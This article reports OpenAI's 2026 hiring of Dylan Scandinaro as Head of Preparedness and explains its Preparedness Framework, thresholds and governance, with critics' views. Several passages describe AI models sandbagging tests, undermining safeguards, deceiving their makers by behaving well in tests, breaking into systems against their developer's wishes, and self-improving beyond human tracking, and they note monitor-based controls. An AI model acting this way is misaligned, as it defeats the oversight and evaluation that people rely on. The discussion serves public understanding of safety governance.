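# OpenAI's appointment of Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness

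## The announcement, the job listing and the new head

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, appointed Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness in February 2026 to lead its work on measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the appointment on X on 3 February. Scandinaro came from Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff partly out of concern about safety. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

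OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to develop AI to benefit humanity. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Athrappully (2025) reported in *OpenAI Looking to Hire ‘Head of Preparedness’ to Tackle AI Dangers* that about 700 million people were using it every week by September 2025. Dario Amodei, once OpenAI's vice president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers, and founded Anthropic the following year. Rogelberg (2025) writes in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial success before safety. Anthropic makes the Claude models, which compete with OpenAI's.

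Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. These models aren't trained for a single task, so their makers discover much of what they can do only by testing them. Some of those abilities could be dangerous. Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that a frontier model causes very large-scale harm or helps someone else cause it. In its policy on such risks, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

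Such harm could come about in two ways. A person might misuse a model to help make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, a risk OpenAI stressed in *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, a recruiting notice for the Preparedness team. Or the model itself might act against its makers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* lists tracking "misalignment propensities" as part of the team's work. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped to found the field, has warned of an extreme version in which an AI much smarter than people takes over. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all endorsed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that all three companies have written policies for severe risks.

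### The vacancy

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) recounts that OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in 2023 with Aleksander Madry of MIT at its head, and that other people held the job before it fell vacant in 2025. The search for a new head had begun by 18 December 2025, the date on an archived copy of OpenAI's job listing, *Head of Preparedness* (2025). Most press reports date the search from a post that Altman wrote on X nine days later, on 27 December.

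OpenAI was looking for someone to lead "the technical strategy and execution" of the Preparedness Framework from within Safety Systems, the department that builds the company's tests, safeguards and safety policies. The work had three main parts. Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Threat models describe in detail how a particular harm could happen, including who would attempt it, what steps they would have to take, and where they would now get stuck. Mitigations are any measures that keep a dangerous ability from doing damage, such as training a model to refuse certain requests.

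The parts depend on one another. If the worry is a small group trying to produce a pathogen, the threat model might identify laboratory troubleshooting as the step where such groups usually fail. Testers would then measure how much a model helps with that step. If it helps a great deal, the mitigation has to deny that help to such groups while keeping it available to ordinary biologists, perhaps by monitoring use or restricting access. A mistake in the threat model affects both the tests and the mitigations, because testers who measure the wrong step can pass a dangerous model. That is presumably one reason OpenAI wanted a single "directly responsible leader" for all three.

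The new head would inform launch decisions, but the listing includes no power to block a release, and the Framework leaves that decision to OpenAI's leadership. In the listing, OpenAI asked the head to guide the interpretation of test results and ensure that they "directly inform launch decisions, policy choices, and safety cases" (a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use). Shibu (2025), in *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000*, went further, writing that the executive would have to "delay, restrict or redesign" products that could cause serious harm. SiliconANGLE included among the duties setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs deployment restrictions. There is some basis for including the thresholds, since OpenAI wanted the head to "refine and evolve" the Framework.

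OpenAI described the team as small and expected its leader to get the Framework adopted by "partnering broadly" with the rest of Safety Systems, with research, engineering, product and policy enforcement, and with outside partners. Much of the job would therefore be getting cooperation from staff who report to somebody else. The preferred candidate would have deep expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, and would have led technical teams or cross-departmental projects. OpenAI also wanted somebody who could balance "scientific depth with operational realities" and deliver on tight timelines. It listed experience with biosecurity or deceptive AI only as a bonus.

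The pay attracted most of the headlines. A copy of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing on an investment firm's jobs board gives an estimated base salary of $555,000, plus equity and a possible performance bonus. Some outlets rounded the salary down to $550,000. OpenAI noted that base pay could vary with skills, experience and market conditions, so the figure is not a guaranteed minimum. The employment was at-will, as is usual in California, so OpenAI could end it at any time. The company offered its chief assessor of catastrophic risk no special protection against dismissal.

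Altman's explanation for the vacancy was broader than the listing's. On 27 December he wrote that models were improving quickly and "starting to present some real challenges". He cited their effect on mental health, which the company "saw a preview of in 2025", and said they had become "so good at computer security they are beginning to find critical vulnerabilities". OpenAI could already measure growing capabilities well, he wrote, but now needed a finer understanding of how people could abuse them and how to limit the damage, both in its own products and in the wider world. He admitted that these questions were hard and had little precedent, and that many ideas that sound good have awkward exceptions.

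Altman's invitation to applicants had more to do with catastrophic risk. He wanted help giving new capabilities to the people who defend computer systems while keeping them from attackers, and he saw a similar problem in releasing biological capabilities. In both areas, the same ability can serve defenders and attackers. A model that finds a software flaw can help its user repair the flaw or break in through it, so a company that removes the ability also takes it away from defenders. The last item was to "gain confidence in the safety of running systems that can self-improve". This refers to AI that carries out the research leading to more capable AI, where the danger is that people lose track of what they are building. "This will be a stressful job," Altman warned, and whoever took it would face difficult work almost immediately.

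Only the cybersecurity part related to a recent forecast by OpenAI. Rogelberg noted that the company had said earlier in December that some of its upcoming models could present a "high" cybersecurity risk. She also described its response, which included training models to refuse harmful requests and improving its monitoring.

Mental health fits the written job description much less well. The duties in the listing mention cyber and biological risks but not mental health, which appears only among the employee benefits. The Framework has no category for it either, since it tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Altman may have meant to widen the job, or he may just have been listing what was on his mind. Mental health was a live issue for OpenAI, and several outlets presented the Head of Preparedness as the person who would deal with such harms.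 In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that more than a million users a week were discussing severe mental distress with ChatGPT, though SiliconANGLE cautioned that the figures do not show that the chatbot caused the distress. The next month, plaintiffs in California filed seven complaints alleging that ChatGPT had drawn three people into delusions and encouraged four others to kill themselves, according to Athrappully.

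### The posts of 3 February

Altman announced his choice 38 days after advertising the vacancy on X. He wrote that he was "extremely excited" to welcome Scandinaro. The appointment mattered now, he said, because events were "about to move quite fast" and OpenAI would soon have "extremely powerful models". These would require "commensurate safeguards" so that OpenAI could go on delivering "tremendous benefits". Altman took the arrival of the powerful models as given and treated safeguards as what would allow OpenAI to keep releasing them. He did not suggest that OpenAI might have to hold a model back if the safeguards were not ready.

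He named no model. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* mentions a possible early example, a new coding model for which OpenAI had recently disclosed a "high" rating in its cybersecurity evaluations.

Altman said that Scandinaro would lead the company's efforts to prepare for severe risks and was "by far the best candidate" for the role. He added that Scandinaro had a hard job ahead, "but I will sleep better tonight". Altman also looked forward to working closely with him on changes that OpenAI would need across the whole company. This was the most substantial promise in the post, because such changes would reach well beyond the small team in the listing, but it was also the vaguest. Altman did not say what would change or by when, which leaves outsiders with little to check the promise against.

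Scandinaro's post was shorter and more sober. He thanked his colleagues at Anthropic and, like Altman, wrote that AI was advancing rapidly. He said its potential benefits were great, as were "the risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm". Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures and correcting them, but an irrecoverable failure leaves no chance of correction, so the safeguards against it have to work before anyone has seen one. Scandinaro ended by saying that there was a lot of work to do "and not much time to do it".

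Some news coverage badly garbled these posts. *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness* (2026), from the Indonesian news site VOI, calls the new head "Dylan Scand", which is part of his X user name, @dylanscand. It also reports his closing line, a call to hurry, as a remark that not much can be done, and says he held "the same position" at Anthropic, for which there is no support. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026) dates the announcement to 4 February, but the posts are dated 3 February. The difference is most likely due to the time difference with India, as StartupTalky converts the salary into rupees for Indian readers.

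The appointment came while other senior people were leaving. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* names three: Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, Andrea Vallone, who worked on model policy, and the economist Tom Cunningham. Current and former employees had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was moving resources from exploratory research to ChatGPT, and several of the recent departures were linked in some way to disagreements over resources and research priorities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment. None of this concerned the Preparedness team directly, but it suggests that a new head who needed other departments' time and computing power would be competing for them.

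### Scandinaro's career before OpenAI

Little information about Scandinaro's career is public. The fullest account comes from StartupTalky, which drew on his LinkedIn profile. By that account, he joined Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, as a product manager in September 2022 and stayed until May 2025. He worked on synthetic data for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Synthetic data is generated by computers rather than collected from people, and developers use it to train models. He was then on Anthropic's technical staff from May 2025 to February 2026. His earlier employers included Everyday Robots, a robotics venture of Google's parent company; Palantir, a data-analysis firm; and Unity Technologies, which makes software for building video games.

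These dates may not be reliable. StartupTalky described Scandinaro's few sentences on X as "an article" criticising damage that AI models had caused, when he had written of risks, so it may have misreported his LinkedIn page too. The DeepMind entry must at least be condensed, since Google did not announce Gemini until 2023. The most recent entry is the only one on which better sources agree, with both The Decoder and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reporting that he had worked on AI safety at Anthropic.

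What he did there is harder to establish. "Technical staff" covers very different jobs, and none of these reports names a paper, an evaluation or a safeguard that he worked on, or mentions how many people he had managed. Compared with the listing, his record shows time at two frontier developers and recent work in safety. Product management may well have prepared him to get departments to work together, which is part of the job. The coverage of his appointment does not show whether he had designed rigorous tests of dangerous capabilities or led a technical team. Altman had presumably seen much more than the public had, but in February 2026 his word was the main public evidence that Scandinaro was the right choice.

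## How the Preparedness Framework works and who decides

When Scandinaro arrived, OpenAI was using the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025 to replace one from December 2023. The 21-page document sets out which abilities OpenAI tests its models for, how dangerous an ability has to be before the company must act, and who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

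### Which dangers count

The policy covers only severe harm (thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms elsewhere. The threshold is much lower in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, where a single incident counts if it kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

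Scale is only one of five criteria. Before OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, which it then measures at each covered deployment, the risk has to be:

- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can trace a causal path from the AI's ability to a severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, in the sense just given;
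- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to put it right.

A model that helps a biology graduate make a known pathogen meets all five criteria. The path from laboratory advice to an outbreak is clear enough, and testers can measure the advice. An outbreak could kill thousands, the graduate could not have made the pathogen with textbooks and a search engine, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. A slow rise in unemployment could do economic damage on the same scale, but it would probably not meet the last criterion, because governments would have time to respond.

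Three areas qualified as Tracked Categories in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five others into a lower tier, Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds: nuclear and radiological weapons, acting for long periods without human direction, surviving and replicating independently, deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging), and undermining safeguards. The last two affect the rest of the policy because a model that hides its abilities could pass every test in the Tracked Categories. OpenAI's answer is to find test methods that overcome sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

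In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that autonomy and replication already belonged in the top tier. He objected more fundamentally to preparing only for dangers the company can describe in advance. He argued that this may work for models whose behaviour people can anticipate, but not for a model more capable than the people who listed the dangers.

### The High and Critical thresholds

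Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm through a new kind of route with no ready precedent. At High, OpenAI must have suitable security while developing the model and safeguards before deploying it. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

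| Tracked Category | High | Critical | Safeguards due at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment | Security controls; protection against misuse before external release |
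| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Security controls; protection against misuse for external release; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
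| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Automates AI research completely | Security controls |

The safeguards required at High depend on which capability reaches that level. A model that is High only in self-improvement must be protected against theft, but not against misuse or misalignment. Mowshowitz pointed out that these rules would let OpenAI sell access to such a model to anyone, though he expected ordinary commercial caution to keep the company from giving competitors something close to an automated researcher.

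The Framework has no matching list for Critical, because OpenAI had not worked out what would be enough. In all three categories, the Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In April 2025 the company had no Critical model and expected to revise the Framework before it had one. The first was Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

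Only the Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a speed. OpenAI equates this threshold with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human labour. Either of two signs is enough to meet it. The early sign is an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists. The late sign is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster time, which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

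A company that takes 20 weeks per generation completes 2.6 generations a year, while one that takes four weeks completes 13. A single four-week generation would not meet the definition, because the pace has to last. If "several months" means 12 weeks, OpenAI would have built three new generations, or 60 weeks' worth of progress at the 2024 rate, before it could confirm that the definition had been met. If it means 16 weeks, the figures are four generations and 80 weeks. A cut from 20 weeks to six would more than triple the speed of progress but would not meet the definition, however long it lasted.

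Mowshowitz did a similar calculation and got three generations, or more likely four, since each new model could speed up work on the next. By then, he wrote, it would be far too late to act. He had heard in reply that the late sign is only a backstop. This is fair, but it means relying almost entirely on the early sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", for which the Framework gives no test. The 2023 version set a lower bar, treating a model as Critical if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency (OpenAI, 2023). Because development has to stop at Critical, raising the bar lets the company go further before stopping.

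### From a test score to a launch

Suppose OpenAI has trained a coding model that turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks, and OpenAI wants to sell it. The model and its scores are invented, but the steps are those in the Framework.

The policy applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, including this one. It would also apply to an agent that only OpenAI staff could use, if the agent substantially advanced the state of the art. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the policy applies. This group of OpenAI leaders from different departments reviews the evidence and recommends what to do.

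OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses, on its most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that would suggest High capability. If that score were 60% on a set of hacking exercises, for example, a result of 72% would suggest that the model has High capability.

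The advisory group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It is supposed to weigh all the evidence along with the score, including how good the tests were. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert hackers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. In this case it asks for a deep dive, and professional hackers who work with the model against a realistic company network find that it can run a whole attack by itself. The group then rates the model High.

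If the model had scored 50%, the group could have recommended no further action without any expert looking closely. Much therefore depends on the automated tests. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it needs them because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and expert tests alone could not keep up. Mowshowitz accepted that automation was inevitable but wanted expert testing whenever a result fell near the threshold.

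Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, raised a related problem in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI treats any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Stein-Perlman argued that a company deciding on a release needs an upper bound. It could get one by adding a margin of safety to the test results, but the Framework does not mention such a margin.

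Staff then write the Safeguards Report. They list the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm and match each to particular safeguards, with a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a standard it must meet. For example, a criminal gang might use the model to shut down hospitals. To reduce that risk, OpenAI could train the model to refuse, monitor its use for signs of an attack, and give the strongest version only to security firms whose identity it has checked. The model might also break into systems against OpenAI's wishes. To guard against that, OpenAI could restrict the model's internet access, have a second AI monitor it, or require a person to approve risky steps. The report must also estimate the remaining risk and identify any notable weaknesses in the evidence.

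The advisory group also reviews this report. If it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, it recommends deployment. Otherwise it can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. In the invented case, testers get past the model's refusals in an afternoon, so the group recommends releasing it only to vetted security firms until OpenAI fixes the problem.

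OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that advice. If it rejects the advice and makes the model generally available, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its test results, its reasons for deploying and, above the High threshold, information about the safeguards. It may summarise or redact these disclosures to protect safety or its intellectual property.

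### Who has the final say

OpenAI sets out who holds which powers in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework. "Leadership" means the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to launch and how much remaining risk to accept, and provides the resources for the work. It also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who serve one-year terms, and the group's chair. The chair settles any decision the group has to make. Leadership can decide without the group, and the Framework says explicitly that the group's members have no power to "filibuster".

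The Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports. The board can, "where necessary", reverse a decision or order a different course, which is the only power in the framework to overrule the chief executive. But Appendix B does not require leadership to wait for the committee before a launch, so the directors may be reviewing a model that millions of people are already using. They could still order OpenAI to withdraw it from its own services, but a reversal would achieve little if the company had already published the model for anyone to download.

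Mowshowitz had wanted separate vetoes for the Preparedness team, the advisory group, leadership and the board, but he concluded that "It's Sam Altman's call." He doubted that the board would overrule Altman in practice, given that the directors had dismissed him in November 2023 and he was back as chief executive within days. Stein-Perlman likewise did not expect the advisory group, the committee or the board to object, or to succeed if they did. The Framework alone can't prove these predictions about how people would behave, though its wording on the advisory group supports them.

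The Head of Preparedness has no formal power anywhere in this chain. Version 2 mentions neither the post nor the Preparedness team. Its closest reference is to "the safety organization leader", who is to oversee the Framework with the advisory group, but this more naturally describes the head of the wider Safety Systems department. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the two posts separately. It allows the Head of Preparedness and several other officials to propose updates to it, while the legal department oversees the update process. For decisions about deployment, it refers readers back to Appendix B.

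The written rules gave Scandinaro no veto over a launch and no guaranteed seat on the Safety Advisory Group. If he thought a release broke the rules, he could raise a concern, as any employee can. He could still have had considerable influence, because the job listing included leading the tests and threat models that the advisory group relies on, although the group has to approve the threat models. Altman could also put him on the group, make him its chair, or designate him to make final decisions, and could later reverse any of these choices.

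The 2023 version defined the Preparedness team's role more clearly than version 2 does. It made the team responsible for designing and running the evaluations and for sending a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and the board. The team could also request an urgent review if a severe risk developed quickly. Leadership was to consult the board when choosing the advisory group, and the directors were to receive documents without having to ask for them. Version 2 drops all of these provisions except the urgent review, which it assigns to an unspecified "we". Neither version gives the team a veto. OpenAI's list of changes describes the governance edits as a clarification.

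Version 1 also had a simpler rule for releases. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. Under version 2, testers measure what the model can do without safeguards, and the advisory group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Mowshowitz disliked the new approach but conceded that it was not a functional change, since both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model once it had enough safeguards.

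The newer method is better in one respect. Under version 1, staff were to repeat the dangerous-capability tests after adding safeguards, to see whether the risk had fallen. As Stein-Perlman explained, repeating the tests shows little because a safeguard may stop every direct request in a test and still fail against a user who tries to get around it. OpenAI now calls the old method flawed.

OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023 it promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In 2025 it promised outside testing only where available and feasible, and only if OpenAI judged that a deployment warranted it. Stein-Perlman called the new promise "weaker but more honest", arguing that OpenAI had ignored the earlier one.

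Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) went further than any of these critics in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They classified the Framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action. They found that the policy requests some evaluations but demands none, and allows the chief executive to bypass both the evaluations and the resulting advice. They establish that nobody below the board has the power to stop the chief executive from launching a model, but some of their other evidence is weaker. They count 21 of 24 recognised types of AI risk as low priorities for evaluation, but the list includes risks such as unequal performance across groups, which OpenAI never meant this policy to cover. Their complaint that the Framework is only a PDF file would also apply to any voluntary policy.

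Leadership also decides whether to change the Framework, after the advisory group reviews the proposed changes and makes a recommendation. OpenAI was revising the Framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

The most contested addition in 2025 was a clause on what OpenAI calls marginal risk. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

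OpenAI reasons that safeguards on one company's model achieve less when attackers can use another company's. If a rival published a model that automated cyberattacks, criminals would use that one, and OpenAI's strict identity checks would mostly inconvenience its legitimate customers. The advisory group also considers other companies' models in the ordinary procedure, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

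*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports harsher views of the clause from two critics. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

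The two bloggers viewed the clause more favorably than most of the document. Stein-Perlman approved of it because he thought a public admission was better than quietly relaxing the rules, though he did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival. Mowshowitz liked the incentive it creates, since a company that uses it has to draw attention to another company's recklessness. He wanted OpenAI to name the other company, and he wanted a trusted third party to confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable and its protections clearly stronger. Without such a check, two companies could each claim to be responding to the other.

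The first condition is probably the weakest. Once a careless rival has raised the level of risk, each further release adds only a little, so every company in turn could truthfully report no meaningful increase. The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful competitor, and it is easy to be safer than a company with almost no safeguards. The duty to announce the change is the most useful of the three, because outsiders at least learn that OpenAI has made it.

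### Persuasion

Version 1 included a persuasion category. At its Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 and did not keep it even as a research subject under the Framework.

OpenAI explained that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through rules for its models' behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would keep studying its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. OpenAI had therefore explicitly placed mental health, which Altman put first when he advertised Scandinaro's job, outside the Framework.

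Several people objected to the decision in written comments to Goldman and Kahn. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might downgrade risks just as their systems were approaching them.

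Persuasion seems to fail the last of OpenAI's criteria because its effects build up slowly and society can respond. Mowshowitz argued that people whom a model has persuaded may not want to respond, so the harm could become irreversible without being sudden. This is a good objection to excluding the most extreme level of persuasion, but a weaker objection to excluding ordinary propaganda, which people can and do counter.

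There is also a practical case for OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion. An AI safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a less clear-cut danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Stein-Perlman also thought removing it was right. OpenAI's later work partly supports this case. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators in 2026, included harmful manipulation again, but described the company's approach as exploratory and set no capability levels for it. It also suggested that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

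### How safe is "sufficiently" safe?

OpenAI presented version 2 as stricter about what it takes to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Stein-Perlman thought the phrase was nearly meaningless, because safeguards that sufficiently minimize a risk are by definition enough for any model, however dangerous, and OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that they work. He also found the thresholds vague. The biological threshold refers to helping novices make a known threat, but that could mean one novice in ten thousand or all of them. The cybersecurity threshold refers to automation, but a model might make human hackers much more dangerous long before it could replace them.

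In the framework's appendix of example safeguards, OpenAI wrote that many of the techniques need further research and that the examples are not a definitive list. It plans to give the details in a Safeguards Report for each release, with standards suited to the particular danger. This is reasonable as engineering, because a safeguard that works against bioterrorists may be useless against hackers. But it means the company sets the standard for each model at about the time it wants to release that model, when the commercial pressure to set a low standard is greatest.

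Stein-Perlman worried most about the standards for misaligned models. The evidence OpenAI would consider includes good behaviour in tests and in the past use of earlier models. But a model trying to deceive its makers could behave well in nearly every case and do something catastrophic only rarely, so tests would probably miss it. He still counted it as progress that version 2 covered misaligned models inside the company at all, since version 1 had only one sentence on the problem.

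In April 2025, Stein-Perlman also wrote that he could not tell which models one of these requirements covers. OpenAI requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity, but it describes the accompanying risk as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. The rule could therefore cover every model rated High for cybersecurity, or only those that can also work alone for long periods. The same question was central to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex ten months later.

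## The case for the appointment

Altman justified the hire by arguing that much more powerful models would arrive soon and would need safeguards to match. Someone had to lead the work of building those safeguards, and that job had been vacant since the previous year.

When OpenAI published version 2 of the Framework, it wrote that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because tests showed that, even without safeguards, they could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It expected that safety would soon depend on effective safeguards instead, which would take "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". A company with harmless models mainly needs good testers, but once its models are dangerous, it also needs someone who can get security engineers, researchers and product managers to finish the safeguards before the launch date.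 The "high" cybersecurity rating for a new coding model suggests that OpenAI had reached that point by February 2026.

Without Scandinaro, the post would probably have stayed vacant longer. Even a competent leader would have been better than a vacancy, so the case for the appointment does not depend on Altman's claim to have found by far the best candidate anywhere.

Altman's promise to work "very closely" with Scandinaro mattered more at OpenAI than it would at many companies. The chief executive makes the final decisions under the Framework, so regular access to him is the closest a Head of Preparedness can come to having power, though he can withdraw that access without announcing it. The publicity also helped a little, because Altman had tied his own reputation to a named person and journalists had a reason to keep asking what became of the job. They did so in August, when the Financial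 Times reported the disputed break-up of the team, as Constantin recounts.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the Framework a year earlier, welcomed the appointment with reservations in *AI 154 Claw Your Way to the Top* (2026). He wrote that he was sleeping "marginally better with Dylan hired", but would sleep better if Altman would say aloud that the preparation was largely meant to stop AI from killing everyone. He also wanted to be confident that Scandinaro would get the resources and authority he needed. He feared that OpenAI had hired him "to teach Defense Against The Dark Arts", the post in the Harry Potter books that no teacher keeps for more than a year.

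Mowshowitz quoted two other reactions, both directed at Altman. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk from AI, called Altman's phrase about continuing to deliver "tremendous benefits" a euphemism for trying not to destroy humanity. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, agreed that powerful models require matching safeguards. But he thought Altman's statement conflicted with what he described as OpenAI's funding of a political committee that attacks politicians who propose to require such safeguards by law.

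None of the three questioned Scandinaro's ability or the need for the job, but none vouched for him either. His former colleagues were best placed to do that, and the reports on the appointment from Bloomberg, The Decoder and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quote nobody at Anthropic.

### What someone from Anthropic could bring

Much of the hire's appeal came from Anthropic's reputation. The Decoder said that Scandinaro's background at Anthropic added "an interesting layer", given how that company began. Someone who has worked on safety there has seen another company handle nearly the same problems and may know which of its methods worked. He might also find it easier to recruit other safety researchers or persuade them that OpenAI was serious about safety.

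OpenAI's and Anthropic's procedures overlap. Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2024 version of that policy, staff wrote a Capability Report on whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold, and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections were good enough. OpenAI has reports with the same names, and acknowledges in a footnote to version 2 of its framework that they parallel Anthropic's.

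Because the two questions are asked separately, if testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, nobody can play down the finding by pointing out that the model usually refuses to help. Refusals belong in the Safeguards Report, where staff have to show that they hold up against people trying to get around them. A newcomer from Anthropic would have had little trouble understanding this system.

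The footnote also weakens the argument. OpenAI published it in April 2025, and Scandinaro joined Anthropic only the following month, if StartupTalky has his dates right. OpenAI adopted the idea without needing to hire him, just as it drew on Meta's published framework for its five criteria. An insider could add knowledge that companies don't publish, such as which tests give misleading results and what staff argue about when the evidence is unclear. Scandinaro had about nine months to learn those things, and he presumably can't share Anthropic's confidential information.

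Scandinaro came from Anthropic. Under the 2024 version of its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer decided with the chief executive whether the evidence in the reports was good enough. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness has no such role. Scandinaro may have learned more from this difference between the policies, and he could have argued for something similar at OpenAI.

### Competition for staff

Bloomberg covered the appointment partly as a business story. Tang (2026) wrote in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that it underscored the "ongoing talent wars" among the largest technology companies. Tang also quoted Mandeep Singh, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst, who said Anthropic had done well to concentrate on guardrails and on its "constitution", the written principles it uses to train Claude. Singh said this had "helped their enterprise adoption", meaning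 sales to businesses.

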